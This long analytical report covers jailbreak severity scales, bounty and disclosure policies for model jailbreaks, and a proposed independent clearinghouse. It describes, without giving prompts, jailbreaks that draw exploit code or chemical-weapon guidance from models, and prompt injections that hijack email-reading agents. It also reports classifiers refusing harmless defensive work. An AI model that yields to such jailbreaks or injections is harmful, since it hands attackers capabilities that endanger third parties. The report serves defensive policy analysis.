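Amazon has said the least. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It isn't clear why Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, met White House officials shortly after the researchers' success. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

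### A new classifier for one technique

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified that the new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. But Anthropic reports only that CAISI praised the safeguards in general, not that it checked this figure, so the only support for the figure is Anthropic's own claim.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so someone who repeats the Amazon researchers' request may get much the same answer from a weaker model. Blocking such requests makes sense if Anthropic wants to keep Fable 5's greater skill away from them in case a harder one follows, but it does little to stop people from getting what the researchers obtained.

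Moussouris had predicted that blocking the technique would also interfere with harmless work, and Anthropic admits that it does. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and will have to defend themselves with the weaker Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's author ran into the blocking while researching jailbreaks with Fable 5, when a question about them sent him back to Opus 4.8. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says how often harmless requests are refused, so outsiders can't weigh the harm to defenders against the benefit.

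### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, neither side could point to an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for cyber defenders. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

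The scorer looks at four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up | Existing tools or weaker models do as well, or the attacker needs expertise to pick out the outputs that work |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets, tasks or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability, which scores 0 |
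| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two and needs little skill with language models | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret, which scores 0 |

Scoring starts with capability gain. If the gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the scores on the four axes to get a provisional level.

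Without the stop at zero, worthless jailbreaks could score quite well. Suppose a widely shared prompt gets a model to explain, every time, an attack that every security course teaches. It would get high marks for ease and discoverability. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a similar example from Anthropic, an SQL injection from common tutorials, which rates CJS-0. At the other end, a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4.

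People can use their discretion to raise the provisional level, but not to lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if the output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new and critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. Other reasons to raise it are that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or that it becomes much worse when combined with other open findings. The rule keeps a developer embarrassed by a high score from arguing it down, but the developer can still score capability gain too low in the first place.

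By Anthropic's test results, the Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0, even though the request was short and soon widely reported. It's less clear whether anyone could use discretion to raise the level of a jailbreak that had stopped at zero. Moussouris thinks the behaviour can't meaningfully be fixed. Anthropic treats that as one of the grounds for a higher level, but she sees it as a reason to leave the behaviour alone, because a model without it would be worse at defence.

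### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Capability gain depends on when it is measured. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that a huge number of programs use. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let an attacker run commands on a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text.

Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no scanner or other model could. The jailbreak's capability gain would have been high, because even expert attackers couldn't easily have found the flaw themselves. If the jailbreak worked only for this flaw, it would have scored 0 for breadth. But the scorers could then have raised its severity level, because Log4Shell was the kind of new and critical vulnerability that Anthropic has in mind.

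The same answer from the same model would be rated CJS-0 today because the available tools have changed. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks a developer should deal with first. But a jailbreak can add nothing to existing tools and still help somebody do harm. If a company never updated an old server, a novice who wouldn't have known how to use a scanner could steal its data after learning about Log4Shell from a chatbot. Anthropic's definition of capability gain emphasises help that is useful to experts "and not only novices", so it gives little weight to this kind of help. It also gives little weight to the help Claude gave the ransomware seller, who had basic coding skills, since plenty of people could already write ransomware.

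Mitchell reads severity more broadly: a jailbreak can also be severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack needs. On that reading, the ransomware seller's gain would be well above zero. Two teams could easily score the same jailbreak differently unless they agree on whose abilities to use as the baseline. They would also have to date the score and list the tools they used for comparison.

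### Open-weight models as the baseline

A newer comparison is consistent with UK AISI's finding that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On a benchmark for writing Chrome browser exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos in 56. If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain a difference that small. On a second test, which Anthropic built, the success rates were 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos.

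CAISI had reported in late September that GLM-5.3 could automate exploits at a level similar to Mythos, less than six months after Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public. Other open-weight models scored far lower, with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 0% on the same measures. A single model release can therefore raise the baseline sharply. If a jailbreak of a Mythos-class model deserved a high score before GLM-5.3 came out, it might deserve a much lower one afterwards, and someone who had read the old score wouldn't know that it had changed.

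That depends on whether GLM-5.3 counts as widely available. Anyone can download it, but running a version without refusals at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. A criminal without the hardware may still gain a lot from jailbreaking a hosted model.

Hosted models with weak safeguards raise a similar question. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it found none for Fable 5 after more than $14,000 of searching. An attacker can go to whichever model is cheapest to break, so a realistic baseline should include competitors' jailbroken models. But a developer could then use another company's carelessness to justify rating jailbreaks of its own models as minor.

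The baseline also affects what Fable 5 should refuse. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow other searches because they help defenders. Under this rule, Anthropic has reason to block less as open-weight models improve. In June Moussouris predicted that many foreign and open-weight systems would match Fable and Mythos within months. GLM-5.3's exploit results suggest she was at least partly right, and they strengthen her complaint about the stricter classifier.

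### Developers grading themselves

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and interpreted the results, which supported its own position. It may well have done this honestly, but a government considering whether to shut down a model has good reason to want a result from someone else.

Resilient Cyber thinks a scale owned by AI companies will have the same credibility problem as software vendors that score their own vulnerabilities. It would prefer that an industry body such as OWASP, which publishes security guidance, take over the work. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project, so he has a stake too. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most, but complains that the company is trying to write rules for the whole industry.

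A developer doesn't always benefit from low severity scores or weak rivals. When Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 was nearly as capable as Mythos, it drew attention to the danger of a competitor's model and also lowered the severity of any jailbreak of Fable 5 on Anthropic's own scale.

CAISI or UK AISI could do the comparison instead. They would need a set of tasks of known difficulty, including some that only the strongest models can do, and a published list of freely available models for comparison. Anthropic has promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with technical staff to help with the tests. With that access, evaluators could measure how much capability a new jailbreak adds without relying on Anthropic's results.

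### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published the closest thing to a revision of Anthropic's draft, called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, found the framework strikingly similar to the draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had worked on it. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime. No company appears to have announced that it has adopted either scale in full.

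The Forum scores four similar axes from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. In Anthropic's draft, high scores on the other three axes can help make up for a small capability gain. A ceiling should keep a famous but nearly useless jailbreak from getting a high rating.

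The Forum's capability gain axis seems to mix two comparisons. A score of 0 means that the jailbreak offers no improvement on existing tools and models, while a 3 means that the jailbroken model is about as capable as one running without safeguards. A jailbreak of a mediocre model might remove every safeguard and still offer nothing that GLM-5.3 doesn't, so it could qualify for either score unless scorers made the comparison with existing tools first.

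The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful. The score means that people should handle it through a platform's usual policies and ordinary security ratings. Anthropic calls the same result "informational", which could more easily lead a busy team to close the report.

### How organisations misused CVSS

Ordinary security ratings have had problems too. For years the US government and much of industry set repair deadlines by a flaw's CVSS score, although CVSS doesn't measure risk. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure that considers factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

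Security teams can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, the third version of EPSS could cover as much risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. A similar system for jailbreaks would be hard to build. EPSS is trained on records of attacks on numbered flaws, but most jailbreaks have no number, and usually only the developer can see who tries them.

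A jailbreak score also describes the technique but not the deployment. If the bookkeeping assistant can only answer questions, a jailbreak that makes it write malware gives the user only text, but if a company has given the same model control of its servers, the jailbreak could let someone run that malware. The company that deploys the model has to adjust the score for this, and Resilient Cyber expects most companies to skip this step, as happened with CVSS.

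OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, may suit these deployments better. It covers jailbreaks as well as problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents, and it deals first with the risks of AI agents, which can act through tools. The bookkeeping company could use something like it to rate its email tool. Anthropic's narrower scale is probably more useful for ranking several jailbreaks of one hosted model.

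The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, measures how many vendors and models a jailbreak works on, how easily it transfers to other forbidden subjects, and how closely the output matches what the attacker wanted. It doesn't subtract what attackers could already do without the jailbreak, so one that gets eight chatbots to repeat information from a library book could outrank one that gets a single model to write a new exploit. Such a ranking may be acceptable for comparing bounty submissions, but it wouldn't have helped the Commerce Department decide what to do about Fable 5.

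### Measuring capability gain in biology

Anthropic's scale covers only computer security, where a tester can run an exploit on an isolated machine and see whether it works. In biology, someone has to carry out the instructions in a laboratory, and even correct instructions may be of little use to a person without practical skill.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use language models or rely on the internet alone while attempting tasks that together modelled part of the work of a virology laboratory. Anthropic makes a similar comparison when it asks whether a model offers more help than an internet search.

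In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The groups were nearly equal in size, so this is about four people compared with five. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the language-model group. The result is therefore compatible with models either nearly doubling a novice's chance of success or reducing it.

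The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This hints at a modest benefit, but the interval includes no benefit. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

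The trial is evidence against the idea that any novice with a chatbot could do this work in 2025. It doesn't settle the matter for current models, which may give better help at the steps where participants failed, or may make little difference because the participants lacked manual skill. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with models from 2026. It also doesn't show how much trained biologists would gain.

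Repeating the experiment would be slow as well as expensive. Hong and colleagues published their results about half a year after the experiment, and AI companies had released newer models by then. A developer that learns of a biology jailbreak has to judge its severity within days, so it would have to rely on written tests and experts' opinions of the answers. The resulting score for capability gain would be much less certain than the score for an exploit that a tester can run.

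## Who is told about a jailbreak, and when it is published

An outsider who finds a jailbreak needs to know whom to tell so that the developer can rate and repair it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied AI companies' published disclosure policies. They took 264 vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a technology research firm, and looked for each vendor's policy on bug bounty platforms, in search engines and on its own website. They found no reporting channel for 96 of the vendors (36%), not even an email address for security reports.

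Of the other 168 policies, only 48 mentioned flaws specific to AI. Piao and colleagues split the relevant text of those 48 into 422 passages and coded each by theme. To check the coding, two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The team then counted how often vendors accepted or excluded each kind of finding.

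| Kind of finding | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The figure for jailbreaks is based on 11 vendors, so if two of them changed their minds it would rise from 27% to 45%. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may also still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has such a policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

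Among vendors that excluded some kind of AI flaw, eight gave too little demonstrable impact as a reason, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned trouble reproducing the finding, and four said the risk was low. Only two said they couldn't patch it, although the difficulty of repair matters a lot in arguments about CVE records.

The study covers policies up to August 2025, so it misses several newer programmes. It also leaves out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, which would include many businesses like the bookkeeping company. Piao and colleagues advise companies that build on someone else's model to forward reports to the model's developer, or to name the AI services they use and link to the right policy. Either would have helped the researcher who found the bookkeeping jailbreak and couldn't tell which model the chatbot used.

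### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI pays most for ordinary security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that since November an exceptional critical finding can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, and up to $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI is also planning a security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). It has kept problems with model behaviour out of its security bounty because they aren't "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" (quoted by Piao and colleagues).

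In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty, for safety and abuse risks that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Its staff can move a report from one bounty to the other. Jailbreaks are excluded from this bounty too. Few people would want to pay for OpenAI's examples, which are a model that uses rude language and one that returns information anyone could find with a search engine, but the exclusion is much broader than that.

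OpenAI may make an exception if a flaw leads directly to "user harm" and has a discrete fix. A jailbreak that gets a model to write a working exploit could fail both conditions, because the person harmed is usually someone other than the user and the fix may be more training.

OpenAI's safety bounty does cover prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff the trouble Google described with prompts that work once in a hundred tries, but it also excludes some serious attacks. If an attacker emails a hidden instruction to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, and it works 10% of the time, about 100 of them lose data. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward is $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggestions for a fix.

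OpenAI runs a private reward programme for biology jailbreaks. In July 2026 it made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The preceding round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, required a single prompt to get answers to all five of OpenAI's biology questions, each in a fresh chat and without setting off moderation. A prompt that succeeded on each question 80% of the time would get through all five only about a third of the time, if the results were independent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A prompt that reliably got an answer to only the most dangerous question could have earned at most a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion.

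### Anthropic's two programmes for jailbreaks

Anthropic also has a private biology programme, which offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers, and can send in reports at any time. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric and has sole discretion over the result.

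Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit.

Anthropic's newer programme for computer security works very differently. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 at the start of July, it invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without an NDA and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Participants can also report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions.

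Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between cyber and biology to outside pressure. Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the government shut down Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, and nothing similar has happened in biology. They may be right, but the subject matter is also a reason. Defenders can use a description of how a model finds software bugs, whereas hardly anyone outside a few laboratories and agencies needs the details of a jailbreak for biological weapons.

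### Google, Meta and xAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. They tried the in-product reporting that Google recommends instead. A user can mark an answer as unsafe with the thumbs-down button, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report, and the form has no place to explain a method that works on many questions. A second form is for content illegal in the user's country, and Google warns that it may not act on these reports.

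xAI asks people to send model problems to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He got an automated reply and nothing else. This is one person's account of one report, and xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

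Something similar may have happened at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that the British security firm Mindgard emailed Moonshot about jailbreaks of two models on 27 July 2026 and wrote again about a week later. Moonshot opened an internal review, but it isn't clear whether the emails or the publicity prompted it.

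A developer may also have a legal motive for not answering. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help someone sue its developer for negligence. This motive is probably weaker than they suggest, because the reporter keeps a copy of the email, and a court might take a worse view of a company that ignored a detailed warning than of one that investigated it.

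They also cite the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Its summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Google got the same grade as two companies that pay for jailbreaks, so the grade evidently depends on much more than how a company handles outside reports.

### What a researcher gains and gives up

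| Programme | Jailbreaks it accepts | Top reward for a jailbreak | Secrecy | Telling other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security and safety bounties | None as a rule; the safety bounty allows exceptions | None as a rule | No standard terms for jailbreaks | No standard terms for jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal | $50,000 | NDA | No clear right |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal | $35,000 | NDA, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent |
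| Anthropic, cyber | Any cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 | None | No NDA; timing agreed with Anthropic | Allowed |
| Google, Meta and xAI bounties | None | None | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons has no paid programme to send it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two private programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but both companies' rules limit them to biology.

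The most a researcher can earn from a jailbreak is less than a third of OpenAI's top reward for a security flaw. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI considers jailbreaks less important, since a company may have to pay more for a rare bug that takes months to find. Anthropic pays nothing for cyber jailbreaks, which is harder to explain. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, the company itself has warned that without well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

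A researcher outside the private programmes can email a weapons jailbreak to Anthropic, so the claim that such a researcher has nowhere safe to report one goes too far. In its security bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from rewards but asks people to report them by email with enough detail to replicate the problem. It makes the same request in its responsible disclosure policy but gives a different address. Neither route requires an application. However, a reporter can't tell who will read the email, or whether Anthropic's promise to acknowledge bounty submissions within three business days applies to it.

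Legal protection is similarly uncertain. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of vendors whose policies mention AI offer some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of other vendors. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. But getting a model to produce harmful output normally breaks the developer's usage policy, and a safe harbour written for security research may not cover jailbreaks.

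Anthropic promises not to sue people who make a good-faith effort to "research and disclose vulnerabilities" under its security policy, and it alone decides who qualifies. In the same policy, it asks people to report jailbreaks by email. Whether the promise protects them may depend on whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, so the dispute over the word could affect their legal risk as well as the CVE list. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that extends the promise to good-faith jailbreak testing.

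Joining a private programme largely solves this problem, because the developer has authorised the testing. But Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who read Amazon's report on Fable 5, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay. Free access to the model and permission to attack it are probably reason enough for some people, but others stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one commenter on OpenAI's biology bounty who thought the work suited their interests well but that an NDA was "a lot to ask".

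### Why keep a jailbreak secret?

A jailbreak may be just text that any reader can copy. Publishing the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's note would have exposed most of the industry at once. Users also can't install a fix. When someone publishes a software flaw too early, an administrator can at least disconnect the affected server, but the future victim of a weapon built with a jailbroken model's help has no similar protection.

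Some people would use a published jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with explosives and attack planning. They mention this to show that the reporting system urgently needs repair, but it is also a good reason not to publish prompts that work.

These are strong reasons for secrecy before a fix. After a fix, the case for openness is in some ways stronger for hosted models than for ordinary software. Under its coordinated disclosure policy, Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details of flaws it finds in other people's software, so that users have time to install the patch. When a developer repairs a hosted model, everyone who uses it through the developer's servers can get the repair at the same time, so they don't need those 30 days.

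Other reasons to delay publication remain. A small change to the prompt may get past the new classifier, and other vendors may not have fixed their models. People who have downloaded an open-weight model may keep the old version indefinitely. A researcher might have to withhold the exact prompt for years.

A researcher can withhold the prompt and still say that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the developer took to fix it. Anthropic's biology NDA forbids even this without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms do more to protect the laboratories' reputations than to protect the public. Some of Anthropic's restrictions are reasonable, because publishing the test questions would spoil the test and publishing details of the classifiers would help attackers. But it probably wouldn't help attackers to learn that Anthropic fixed an unspecified jailbreak in, say, three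 weeks.

The NDAs can also stop participants from warning people who could act on the information. A business that puts Claude in its own product could take precautions while Anthropic works on a fix, but a participant in the biology programme who knows of a jailbreak can't tell that business without Anthropic's permission. Nor can they tell Google or a government testing body without it.

### The clearinghouse proposal

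Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now. They say NDAs should still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and to tell governments and other affected vendors. They also ask developers to publish their grading rubrics, run year-round programmes that cover many kinds of harm, and share data on jailbreaks and remedies with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share such data, but nobody has published how much they use it.

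Some of this has begun. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes now run continuously, and the Frontier Model Forum's severity framework is a start on a shared rubric. But Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the framework as a measure for bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology bounties would need a different rubric.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports year-round and verify submitters' identities. Its staff and outside specialists would grade each jailbreak, then notify every affected laboratory and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The laboratories would have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would pay the researcher a reward from a fund that the laboratories contribute to. For each model, it would publish the number of jailbreaks,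 their severity and how long the fixes took.

The proposed clearinghouse is modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI already routes reports to CERT/CC, but the clearinghouse would also test jailbreaks, grade them and pay for them. A researcher with a jailbreak that works on five models could submit it once, and no single vendor could keep it secret indefinitely.

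The clearinghouse would also collect many of the world's most dangerous prompts in one place, making it a target for thieves and spies. Telling all the laboratories at once also means that many more people know about a jailbreak before anyone has fixed it. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by first testing which models are vulnerable and then sending each developer only what it needs. It would still have to decide what to send a company that has ignored earlier reports.

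The identity checks are a sensible precaution for biology, but they would deter some of the people FLARE-AI's anonymous reporting is meant to attract. The clearinghouse could also be less independent than it looks, because every laboratory would have input into its rubric and the laboratories would fund its rewards. Gleave also has an interest here, since he runs FAR.AI, which does the kind of testing a clearinghouse would need.

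Coordination doesn't guarantee that vendors will respond. CERT/CC published its note on the two jailbreaks with hardly any vendor statements. A clearinghouse that published each company's response times would have more influence, because customers and regulators could compare them.

Part of this already exists commercially. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, buys jailbreaks that work on different companies' models. 0DIN claims it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when Amazon's made headlines. Without independent grades, outsiders can't tell whether those 11 were as minor as Anthropic considered Amazon's, or whether some were much worse.

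### What could be published, and when

A publication deadline puts pressure on vendors to fix ordinary software flaws. If the vendor does nothing for, say, 90 days, the researcher publishes the details, and users can at least protect themselves. Deadlines work poorly for dangerous jailbreaks, because everyone involved knows that a responsible researcher won't publish a prompt for making chemical weapons, however long the developer stalls.

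The researcher can still publish the developer's failure to respond. Barton-Cooper did this in August 2026, when he and Gleave wrote about the report he had sent to xAI about ten months earlier. They gave the date, the kind of harm and the lack of a reply, but not the method. Readers had to take his word that the jailbreak worked. An independent body that had tested it could have confirmed that it did without revealing anything more.

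How long to wait before publishing a jailbreak depends on what it gives an attacker. If it only makes a model swear, the finder can publish it immediately. If it gives access to a restricted capability, the prompt should first go only to the developer, other vendors whose models it works on, and a government evaluator or clearinghouse. Businesses that use the model also need an early warning, but it can be limited to the kind of request involved and the settings they should change.

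Once the developer has fixed the jailbreak, or after an agreed period if it hasn't, the researcher could publish the affected service, the dates of the report and the repair, and a severity grade from someone other than the developer. A few months seems long enough in most cases, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe that period as customary in software. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique much faster, although it had an unusually strong reason to hurry. If the repair is still weak, the researcher should leave out even the name of the general technique, because it may help an attacker find a variant.

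Developers can use the full prompt for regression tests, and researchers can use it to check a claim, but both can get it privately. Publishing it openly makes sense once it no longer works on any widely used model with a comparable capability, or once freely available tools can do the same thing, though nobody can predict how long that will take.

### What the government hears

Since Amazon's call to officials about Fable 5, Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about serious jailbreaks itself. In its June post on bringing back Fable 5, Anthropic said it would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the appropriate government counterparts, and share the new safeguards with them for independent testing. It also said a team would monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

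Anthropic also promised to take part in a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up. That may not include sending it jailbreaks. The clearinghouse could take only software bugs, including those that AI models find in other companies' products, and Anthropic lists its promise to report jailbreaks separately.

These commitments are voluntary, although Anthropic says it wants strong regulation to apply the same rules to every frontier developer. Such regulation would have to define which jailbreaks a company must report. Anthropic has promised to report "significant" ones, and it regarded every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor. By that standard, it might not have told the government about the jailbreak that led officials to restrict the model.
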